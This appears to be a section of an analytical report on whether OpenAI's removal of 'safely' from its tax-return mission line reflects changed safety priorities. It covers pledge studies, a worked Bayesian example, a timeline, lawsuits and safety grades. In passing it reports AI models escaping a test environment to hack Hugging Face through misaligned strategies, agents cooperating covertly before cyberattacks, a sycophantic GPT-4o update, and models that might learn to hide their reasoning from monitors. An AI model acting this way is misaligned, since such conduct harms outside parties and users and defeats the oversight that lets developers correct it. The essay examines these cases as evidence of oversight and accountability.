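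Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, checked whether companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose changed their rules to match it. They collected more than 600 documents from 128 public companies, covering the two years after the statement. Almost 100 companies updated their governance guidelines in that time, but almost none changed the description of their purpose, and most of the updated guidelines still put shareholders first. When shareholders at 26 companies proposed steps to carry out the statement, all 26 opposed the proposals.

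Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the legal violations of 141 signatories with those of 3,961 other companies, weighted so that the two groups were similar in size, profitability and other financial measures. The signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have a recorded violation of federal rules in 2018 or 2020. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental ones, and it did not shrink after the companies signed.

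Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same statement in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. They found that signatories were slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Signatories also had higher ratings for their treatment of employees and communities, and those ratings later improved.

The disagreement is largely about how to measure good behaviour. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that rating agencies scored the signatories well too, but argued that these ratings mostly reflect how much a company discloses. Dammann and Lawrence accept that the ratings are controversial but reply that investors care about them anyway. Violations are the better measure for someone worried about a dangerous product, because a rating that rewards disclosure could rise while the product got worse. The Russia result doesn't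 depend on ratings, but the effect was small.

### Nonprofits that edited their tax returns

In his doctoral dissertation, *Taking Nonprofits at Their Word*, Berlan (2013) tracked how 152 internationally active American nonprofits described their purpose on Form 990. He and a colleague read nearly 2,000 returns covering 1997 to 2010 and found 266 changes of wording, roughly one for every seven returns. They judged that 131 of these, slightly under half, altered the range of activities the mission allowed, and that the rest changed only the language.

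The number of edits jumped in the returns for 2008, when the IRS redesigned the form and made the mission more prominent. Berlan considered the financial crisis as a cause, but the increase did not continue in 2009 and 2010, so he concluded that the new form was the main cause. He thought some charities had changed their missions years earlier and corrected the form only when the redesign drew their attention to it. This is a close precedent for the innocent explanation of OpenAI's edit.

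He also tested the common fear that funders pull nonprofits away from their missions. The share of a charity's income that came from government had no significant relationship with mission changes, and most of his other financial measures predicted them poorly. This is weak evidence against assuming that money explains an edit, but unlike OpenAI, these charities had no investors waiting for shares.

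Berlan later interviewed people at several nonprofits and described what he learned in The Conversation's *What the staff does matters more than what's in an organization's mission*. Many could not recall their official mission statement but had a clear idea of what their organisation was for. That shared idea guided the work, and it changed more often than the official text. Federal agencies had recently deleted phrases from their missions, such as the immigration service's reference to "a nation of immigrants", and he argued that this would have little effect if the staff kept their beliefs. This was a prediction rather than a result, and it assumes that the leaders who change the text don't also change the staff.

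The closest parallel to OpenAI's edit comes from a December 2025 analysis by Ellis Simani, a data reporter at ProPublica. He compared the missions on Forms 990 filed that year with those on each charity's previous return. He searched for about 20 terms, used AI to flag subtler edits, and had reporters review the results by hand. More than 1,000 charities had removed or toned down language about race, inequality and disadvantaged groups. President Trump had ordered his administration to root out what he called illegal diversity programmes, which exposed charities to investigations and funding cuts.

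ProPublica contacted hundreds of these charities, and nearly all declined to discuss the edits in depth. Those that did mostly denied that their work had changed. The head of the Galt Foundation, which finds jobs for people with disabilities, called the edit a business decision and said the actual mission was the same. The National Association of Community Health Centers distinguished between its real mission and the text on its tax form. Three charities said they had dropped the words earlier, in routine planning. But some charities also made other changes. Teach for America, which places graduates as teachers in poorer schools, removed a section of its website and changed a senior leader's job title.

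These charities had reason to play down their edits, and Simani did not measure whether their services changed. Still, the timing shows that many charities cut words because of who might read them. About half reported no government funding, so even charities with no grants to lose were cautious. OpenAI could likewise have shortened its mission to please investors or its lawyers without intending to do anything differently. The critics would reply that they are worried about OpenAI wanting to please investors.

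### Why a deletion may reveal more than an addition

A company can easily add a commitment to its public statements. Stanford University (2025) described a study of companies that had been through a public controversy over diversity. Afterwards, the companies were nearly 18 percent more likely to mention diversity in the documents they send to shareholders before a vote, but the researchers found no significant change in whom the companies employed. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's addition of "safely" in the 2022 return is weak evidence that it had become more careful.

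Dammann and Lawrence explain why an easily made promise can still carry some information. A chief executive who signs a statement and then acts against it risks public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. An executive who never meant to keep the promise is more likely to be caught breaking it, and so takes a greater risk by signing. Sincere executives should therefore be somewhat more likely to sign.

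The same logic makes a deletion more revealing. A company that expects to break a promise gains by withdrawing it beforehand, while one that means to keep it gains almost nothing and may get bad press. But this inference holds only if the company expects people to notice. Few people read a charity's tax return, so OpenAI may have seen little risk in either keeping or dropping the word.

The best evidence that small edits can matter comes from company financial reports. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) compared the annual and quarterly reports of US public companies from 1995 to 2014 with each company's earlier ones. Companies usually repeat last year's text, so changing it takes some deliberate effort. Those that changed their wording most later did worse. An investor who bet against them and bought the companies that changed least would have earned an extra 0.34 to 0.58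 percent a month over the following year. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, because investors had missed the edits.

This supports Ebrahim, who also found a change that others had overlooked in a repetitive document. However, companies can face lawsuits for hiding bad news from shareholders, and 86 percent of the changes were negative in tone. In the researchers' main example, the medical products company Baxter added warnings about its infusion pumps about two months before the press reported a crackdown by regulators and then a recall. Baxter was disclosing a specific problem it knew about, whereas OpenAI removed a general promise without disclosing any such problem.

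Companies can also drop a word and keep the practice. S&P 500 companies used the abbreviation "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) 68 percent less in their filings in 2025 than the year before, according to figures from the Conference Board, a business research group, reported by HR Dive. Over the same period, the share of these companies that disclosed oversight of the subject by a board committee rose from 72 to 79 percent. Yet 21 percent also reduced or removed their diversity targets and measurements, so a sizeable minority changed more than their vocabulary. OpenAI has a shorter mission and a safety committee with new formal powers, so it looks more like the majority, at least on paper.

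### An example with numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The update depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for OpenAI.

Take the claim that OpenAI's leaders gave safety a lower priority in late 2025 than a year earlier. Suppose that an outsider who hasn't seen the tax return thinks this is 40 percent likely. Suppose also that a company whose priorities had shifted would have a 30 percent chance of removing every mention of safety from its mission line, compared with 10 percent for a company whose priorities had not. The updated probability is then:

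(0.40 × 0.30) / (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.18 = 67 percent

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies in OpenAI's position, priorities have shifted at 400, and 120 of those make the edit. Of the other 600, 60 make it. Priorities have therefore shifted at 120 of the 180 companies that make the edit, or two-thirds.

OpenAI took its new line from its 2018 Charter. A company with unchanged priorities would usually remove safety this way, by pasting in its standard mission. If 80 percent of the 60 such companies do so, that is 48. A company that had lost interest in safety has more options, such as crossing out the safety words or writing something new. If 40 percent of the 120 such companies use the older wording, that is also 48. The probability that a company making this edit has shifted its priorities is then 48 out of 96, or 50 percent. The edit still counts as evidence of a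 shift, but it raises the outsider's estimate by only 10 points instead of 27.

The outsider's starting point matters at least as much as the edit:

| Probability before seeing the return | After learning that all mention of safety is gone | After learning that the new line is older public wording |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 25 percent | 14 percent |
| 40 percent | 67 percent | 50 percent |
| 70 percent | 88 percent | 78 percent |

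A critic could argue that the 40 percent figure for the older wording is too low, because a company that wanted to drop a promise discreetly would have good reason to reuse an old official sentence. If 80 percent of the companies that had shifted also chose the older wording, the probability of a shift would return to 67 percent. How much the Charter helps OpenAI therefore depends on how calculating one thinks the company was.

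Berlan's data offer a rough check on the other assumptions. The charities he studied made a substantive change in about 7 percent of their returns, whereas 18 percent of the imaginary companies make the edit. The higher figure is reasonable for OpenAI, which was changing its name and structure and had already edited its mission line in four of the previous seven years. But a habit of editing the line also makes another edit more likely whatever OpenAI's priorities, which is a reason to raise the 10 percent figure and so lower the result.

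### How well the studies fit OpenAI

None of these studies measures AI safety. They mostly measure profits, share prices and ratings. Federal violations are the most relevant measure, but AI has no long public record of penalties like the one for workplace accidents and pollution. Raghunandan and Rajgopal could also follow their companies for only two years after the statement. The worst AI accidents would be rare, so a company could cut back on safety for much longer than that before anything visibly went wrong.

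The research on companies is also mainly about promises they made rather than withdrew. Berlan and ProPublica studied withdrawn wording, but neither checked whether charities that deleted a commitment later neglected it. The charities they studied also did the work described on their own returns, whereas OpenAI's products come from the business rather than the charity.

Researchers could run a better test by matching the charities that ProPublica identified with similar ones that kept their wording, then comparing whom each group serves over the next few years. But the charities that changed their wording did so under threat from the government, and nobody has shown that OpenAI was under a comparable threat to remove "safely".

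## What OpenAI did about safety before and after the change

OpenAI's conduct on safety had no obvious turning point in November 2025, when Altman signed the tax return that left out "safely". The biggest known change to its safety rules had come seven months earlier, in April. After the signing, OpenAI lost several safety leaders and disclosed that its models had hacked another company. It also let outsiders examine its models more closely and reported more of its own mistakes.

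Three developments other than a loss of interest in safety could also explain the bad news about OpenAI. Its models became more capable, so a lapse that would once have been harmless could now do damage. More people used them, so rare harms happened more often. Courts, reporters and regulators also paid closer attention, so the public heard about more of what went wrong.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
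| May 2024 | OpenAI disbands its superalignment team |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI publishes a looser version of its safety framework |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes the restructuring |
| **17 November 2025** | **Altman signs the return without "safely"** |
| December 2025 | OpenAI starts a blog for its alignment research |
| February 2026 | News breaks that OpenAI has disbanded its mission alignment team |
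| 24 March 2026 | The Foundation promises to invest at least $1 billion within a year |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI over ChatGPT |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face |
| Late July 2026 | OpenAI breaks up its Preparedness team, according to a report it denies |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI |
| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI announces that four outside groups will assess its models from inside the company |

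### Before the edit

According to Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, the superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was responsible for managing the existential risks of a future superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when the company's most recent tax return still had "safely" in its mission statement.

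The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for checking whether a new model could help to cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and for deciding what to do about it. OpenAI published a new version on 15 April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described these changes for Fortune:

- OpenAI would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring afterwards.
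- It had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk. It would now consider releasing a "high risk" one if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.
- It no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions that someone has trained further for a particular purpose.
- If another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI might adjust its own requirements.

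The new rule on high-risk models is less alarming than it sounds. OpenAI described the framework the same day in an OECD questionnaire, the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* (2025), where "High" is a score for a model's capabilities. A model with this score needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI can release it, and a model with a "Critical" score needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. As models improve, more of them will reach these scores, so OpenAI needed a rule for handling them. This explains the change well, although OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are sufficient.

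The clause about other developers is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI's model is no safer when a rival releases a dangerous one. OpenAI could argue that its restraint prevents little harm once a similar system is available. But if every company reasons like this, they will all end up only as careful as the least careful one. Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, rather than safety, governed OpenAI's decisions.

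In the framework's clause, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its own standards if a careless rival went ahead. This is also hard to reconcile with the Charter, where OpenAI promised to stop competing if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first.

Marcus and Steven Adler are not known to have commented on the tax return, but both criticised the framework. Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework, which he said nobody had strictly required. Other experts praised the framework's clearer risk categories and its new attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards. One safety researcher, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable to address persuasion through the terms of service because the risk is so hard to test in advance.

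The clause about rivals is the best evidence from these years that commercial competition was weakening OpenAI's commitments. Growth in users can't explain it, and closer scrutiny would normally push a company towards stricter rules. But OpenAI adopted the clause while its latest tax return still included both "safely" and the financial clause, so a change of priorities, if there was one, had begun well before OpenAI edited its mission statement.

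Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that expert reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic was never a nonprofit and had no mission line to change, so industry-wide competition explains the retreat better than OpenAI's restructuring does.

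### The mission alignment team and other departures

In the week of Ebrahim's article, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

Accounts of the team's work differ. Platformer reported that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. TechCrunch called it a safety team, and Panda wrote that its purpose was to keep OpenAI's models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values.

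Platformer's description is probably right. The Chinese site 科学网 likewise reported that the team was responsible for carrying out OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and that Achiam had worked with the head of global affairs on government regulation that fitted the mission. Other OpenAI groups, called Safety Systems and Alignment, do the company's technical safety research. The confusion is understandable because "alignment" usually refers to technical research and Achiam had spent years as a safety researcher.

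OpenAI therefore did not lose a technical safety team in February 2026. This makes the episode weaker evidence about the safety of its products, but more relevant to Ebrahim's main subject, who at OpenAI is responsible for upholding the mission. Neither stronger models nor closer scrutiny would be a reason to close the team it did close, but that team had only seven people, and Achiam's new job overlapped with the old one. OpenAI described the new job as studying how AI would reshape society and helping institutions prepare, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026).

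Achiam held the post for less than six months. In early July he announced that he would leave on the 24th, saying that he had no particular reason and that he could also work for the mission outside a leading laboratory. He ended his message with a dedication to safe AGI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had by then joined OpenAI to run a team called Strategic Futures, so the company still had someone working on similar questions.

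Other safety leaders who left that summer included Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes much wider executive turnover before the planned stock market listing. Altman's deputy, the chief revenue officer, and a former chief operating officer all left within about a month. One unnamed source told Axios that people saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Because executives outside safety also left, the departures alone can't show that safety had become less important to OpenAI.

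A dispute over the Preparedness team matters more because it assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report for The Next Web in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added OpenAI's denial and admitted that the site should have asked the company for comment first. OpenAI said it had "not disbanded" the team and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. They all report to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety.

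Both sides agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject, but they disagree about whether there is still a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team had the whole picture, which is reasonable because some dangers involve more than one subject. For example, a model that is good at hacking is a bigger problem if it also tries to avoid oversight. But nobody appears to have lost a job, and a company could divide the work this way without doing less of it.

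Critics describe these events as part of a longer pattern. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety teams dissolved in roughly two years: superalignment, AGI Readiness, mission alignment and Preparedness. It places the end of the Preparedness team right before the Hugging Face incident, but the date given by the Financial Times would put it afterwards.

The count of four teams is weak evidence of a link between the pattern and the tax return, because OpenAI ended two of them before it removed "safely". Of the other two, one was not a technical safety team and the other may still exist.

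### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

The lawsuits that Ebrahim cited in February 2026 were part of a growing number. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, describes a wave of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google. The plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed people's self-harm before their suicides.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the complaints allege the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to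 work with the states on industry-wide policies.

Even if every allegation is true, the lawsuits are poor evidence of when OpenAI's priorities changed. People usually sue months or years after the harm. The cases Ebrahim cited were already under way three months after Altman signed the return, so they are almost certainly about versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI released while its mission statement included "safely".

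Growth in the number of users would also increase the number of lawsuits. Suppose a chatbot contributes to serious harm for one user in ten million each year. That would be 30 people a year with 300 million users and 90 with 900 million, even though the product is equally safe. To show that ChatGPT had become more dangerous, critics would need the rate of harm per user, which the number of lawsuits doesn't measure. Publicity increases the number of lawsuits further, because once a few families have sued, others learn that they can.

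One documented failure fits what the lawsuits describe. In 2025, while its mission line still included "safely", OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model had become overly flattering or agreeable. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey of companies, OpenAI presented this as a successful use of its ability to restore an older version quickly. That is fair, but OpenAI had still released the update to the public.

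OpenAI has since improved how it tests for such problems. Its older tests for self-harm and emotional reliance used prewritten conversations. In the new tests, introduced with GPT-5.3 Instant, a simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes, so problems that build up over a long exchange can appear. OpenAI now runs these tests before launches. It also consults an expert council on well-being and has set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, a small amount for a company of its size.

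The new tests are some evidence against the idea that OpenAI stopped caring about safety after the edit. They don't prove that it cared more, since a company worried only about money would also have good reason to run them once families and states had started to sue.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion the week before. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities at the time. The models got out of their test environment and reached the open internet.

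OpenAI first understood the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security failure. It later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, because their tasks were hard. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI called the incident the most severe activity of this kind that it had found from its models. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR, an independent group that tests AI models, published its own investigation the same day.

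Stronger models are part of the explanation, because a model that can't hack won't break into another company however careless its developer is. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked other companies. Anthropic has a different legal structure and still has "responsibly" in its statement of purpose, so an edit to OpenAI's tax return is an unlikely cause.

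But capability does not explain why the containment failed, and OpenAI had some warning that it might. The model mainly responsible was one OpenAI used only internally. Before the incident, the company told the Future of Life Institute that it had given its own staff broad access to a recent model before outside testers finished their safety tests. The institute's reviewers recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before giving staff such access.

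OpenAI had also warned in the same survey that a model with strong hacking skills could plausibly succeed if it tried to escape or sabotage research, and said it was speeding up work on safeguards. Those safeguards were not good enough by July. Many of OpenAI's other safety rules, including the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release, are of limited use against a model that does damage before release.

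The accident is some evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because the company chose how quickly to build stronger models and how quickly to improve its containment. But it doesn't show that those priorities had changed. A company that put the same effort into safety every year while its models became much better at hacking would eventually have had this accident. Critics could reasonably reply that the same effort was no longer enough.

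OpenAI took several steps afterwards:

- By 19 August it was strengthening the safeguards on its most advanced models, as Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reported.
- A week later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) set out further work on security, monitoring and alignment.
- In September it disclosed several other safety incidents and created a process for disclosing future ones.
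- It asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits.

The *OpenAI Report Card* objects that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary. It also points out that the company disclosed the other incidents only after the one that made headlines. By then California's attorney general had announced his investigation, so outside pressure may explain the new openness just as well as concern for safety.

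Other regulators followed. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, which would mean it doesn't cover tests like these.

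These inquiries are a form of closer scrutiny, and the federal and European ones treat OpenAI and Anthropic alike. The inquiries could still produce the missing evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew about the risks of internal models and what they decided to do.

### Research, outside testing and the Foundation's money

OpenAI started its alignment research blog a month after Altman signed the return. Its posts cover subjects like training AI agents to report their own misbehaviour and finding unknown kinds of misalignment in real use. OpenAI also released the tests it uses to measure how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

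In May 2026 OpenAI reported that it had accidentally scored the chains of thought of some released models during training, a practice it had publicly urged developers to avoid. Many researchers worry that such scoring teaches a model to write reasoning that looks good while concealing what it is really doing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and had found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour, and outside scrutiny does not easily explain it, because outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering the mistake.

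Published research is a better measure of a company's openness than of its effort on safety, because it can publish more safety work while its other work grows much faster.

Outside groups test OpenAI's models before release. They include METR and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no financial ties to these three. It gave outside testers a version of a recent model that lacked the training to refuse harmful requests, and let those who needed it read the model's chain of thought. At least one tester had continuous access for more than two weeks.

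OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over the results. Testers need its approval to publish what they find before a release, and it has the final say over what appears in its own safety report on the model. METR published its own report after OpenAI's review and said the review had not changed its conclusions.

The arrangement that began in November 2026 goes further. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The invitation is only weak evidence that OpenAI still cares about safety, because the company also needed to reassure regulators and future shareholders four months after the incident and ahead of a listing. The assessors' findings will be more informative.

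The most direct measure of OpenAI's priorities would be the share of its researchers and computing power it gives to safety each year. The Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many technical staff worked in each of their safety teams. OpenAI named its teams and their leaders but gave no staff numbers and did not mention computing power. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its safety work is growing faster or slower than the rest of the company.

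On 24 March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of its $25 billion commitment within 12 months, with AI resilience as a core focus. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the Foundation to lead the resilience work, which includes support for independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. The Foundation now lists AI resilience as one of three programmes, alongside life sciences and civil society.

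It had paid out far less by the end of 2025. Its grants that year, for all purposes, were less than 0.2 percent of $25 billion. No figure was found for its 2026 payments on AI resilience. The deadline for the first $1 billion is March 2027.

This money complicates the claim that OpenAI chose profit over safety, because the deal that gave investors ordinary shares also made the charity rich enough to promise it. But a much richer charity would normally give more to everything, so larger grants are weak evidence of its priorities. The share of its giving that goes to resilience would be better evidence. The programme is also meant mainly to protect society from AI in general, while OpenAI Group decides how much to spend on making ChatGPT safe.

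### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute has graded OpenAI several times, most recently in July 2026. A panel of seven researchers and governance experts looked at 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and companies' survey answers. Each expert graded the areas from A to F, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

OpenAI received a C, with a score of 2.28 on a scale where 4.0 is an A. It ranked second of nine companies, behind Anthropic (2.66) and ahead of Google DeepMind (2.01). OpenAI had scored 2.10 in the institute's summer *AI Safety Index* in July 2025 and 2.31 in the winter edition that December. Its grade fell from C+ to C between December and the following July, but its score fell by only 0.03 points, which is too little to be meaningful when the scores depend on seven people's judgement.

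The grades for each area changed more. The table compares the July 2026 grades with those in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, published a few weeks after Altman signed the return.

| Area | OpenAI, December 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
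| Existential safety | D | D+ | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C+ | C | B- | B |
| Information sharing | B | B- | A- | B+ |

OpenAI's rating fell most in risk assessment, where Anthropic's fell just as far. The most likely reason is that the reviewers expected more of both companies as their models became more dangerous. They still ranked OpenAI first there because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers.

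In governance, the area closest to Ebrahim's argument, OpenAI's grade fell while Anthropic's rose. Stronger models don't explain that difference, so it gives the critics some support. But the change is small, and governance is a broad category that also includes how a company treats whistleblowers. In current harms, the area closest to the lawsuits, OpenAI improved slightly. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use since December, however, so the two grades are not strictly comparable.

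The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, has accused the companies of racing to the bottom. This could make all the grades harsh, but it should matter less for comparisons between companies or over time. The reviewers also found that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match how the companies behaved. They concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

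They asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, its internal panel on dangerous capabilities. They also asked it to commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI had said in the survey that it had no written policy requiring it to notify anyone outside the company.

The reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the C grade does not reflect the incident.
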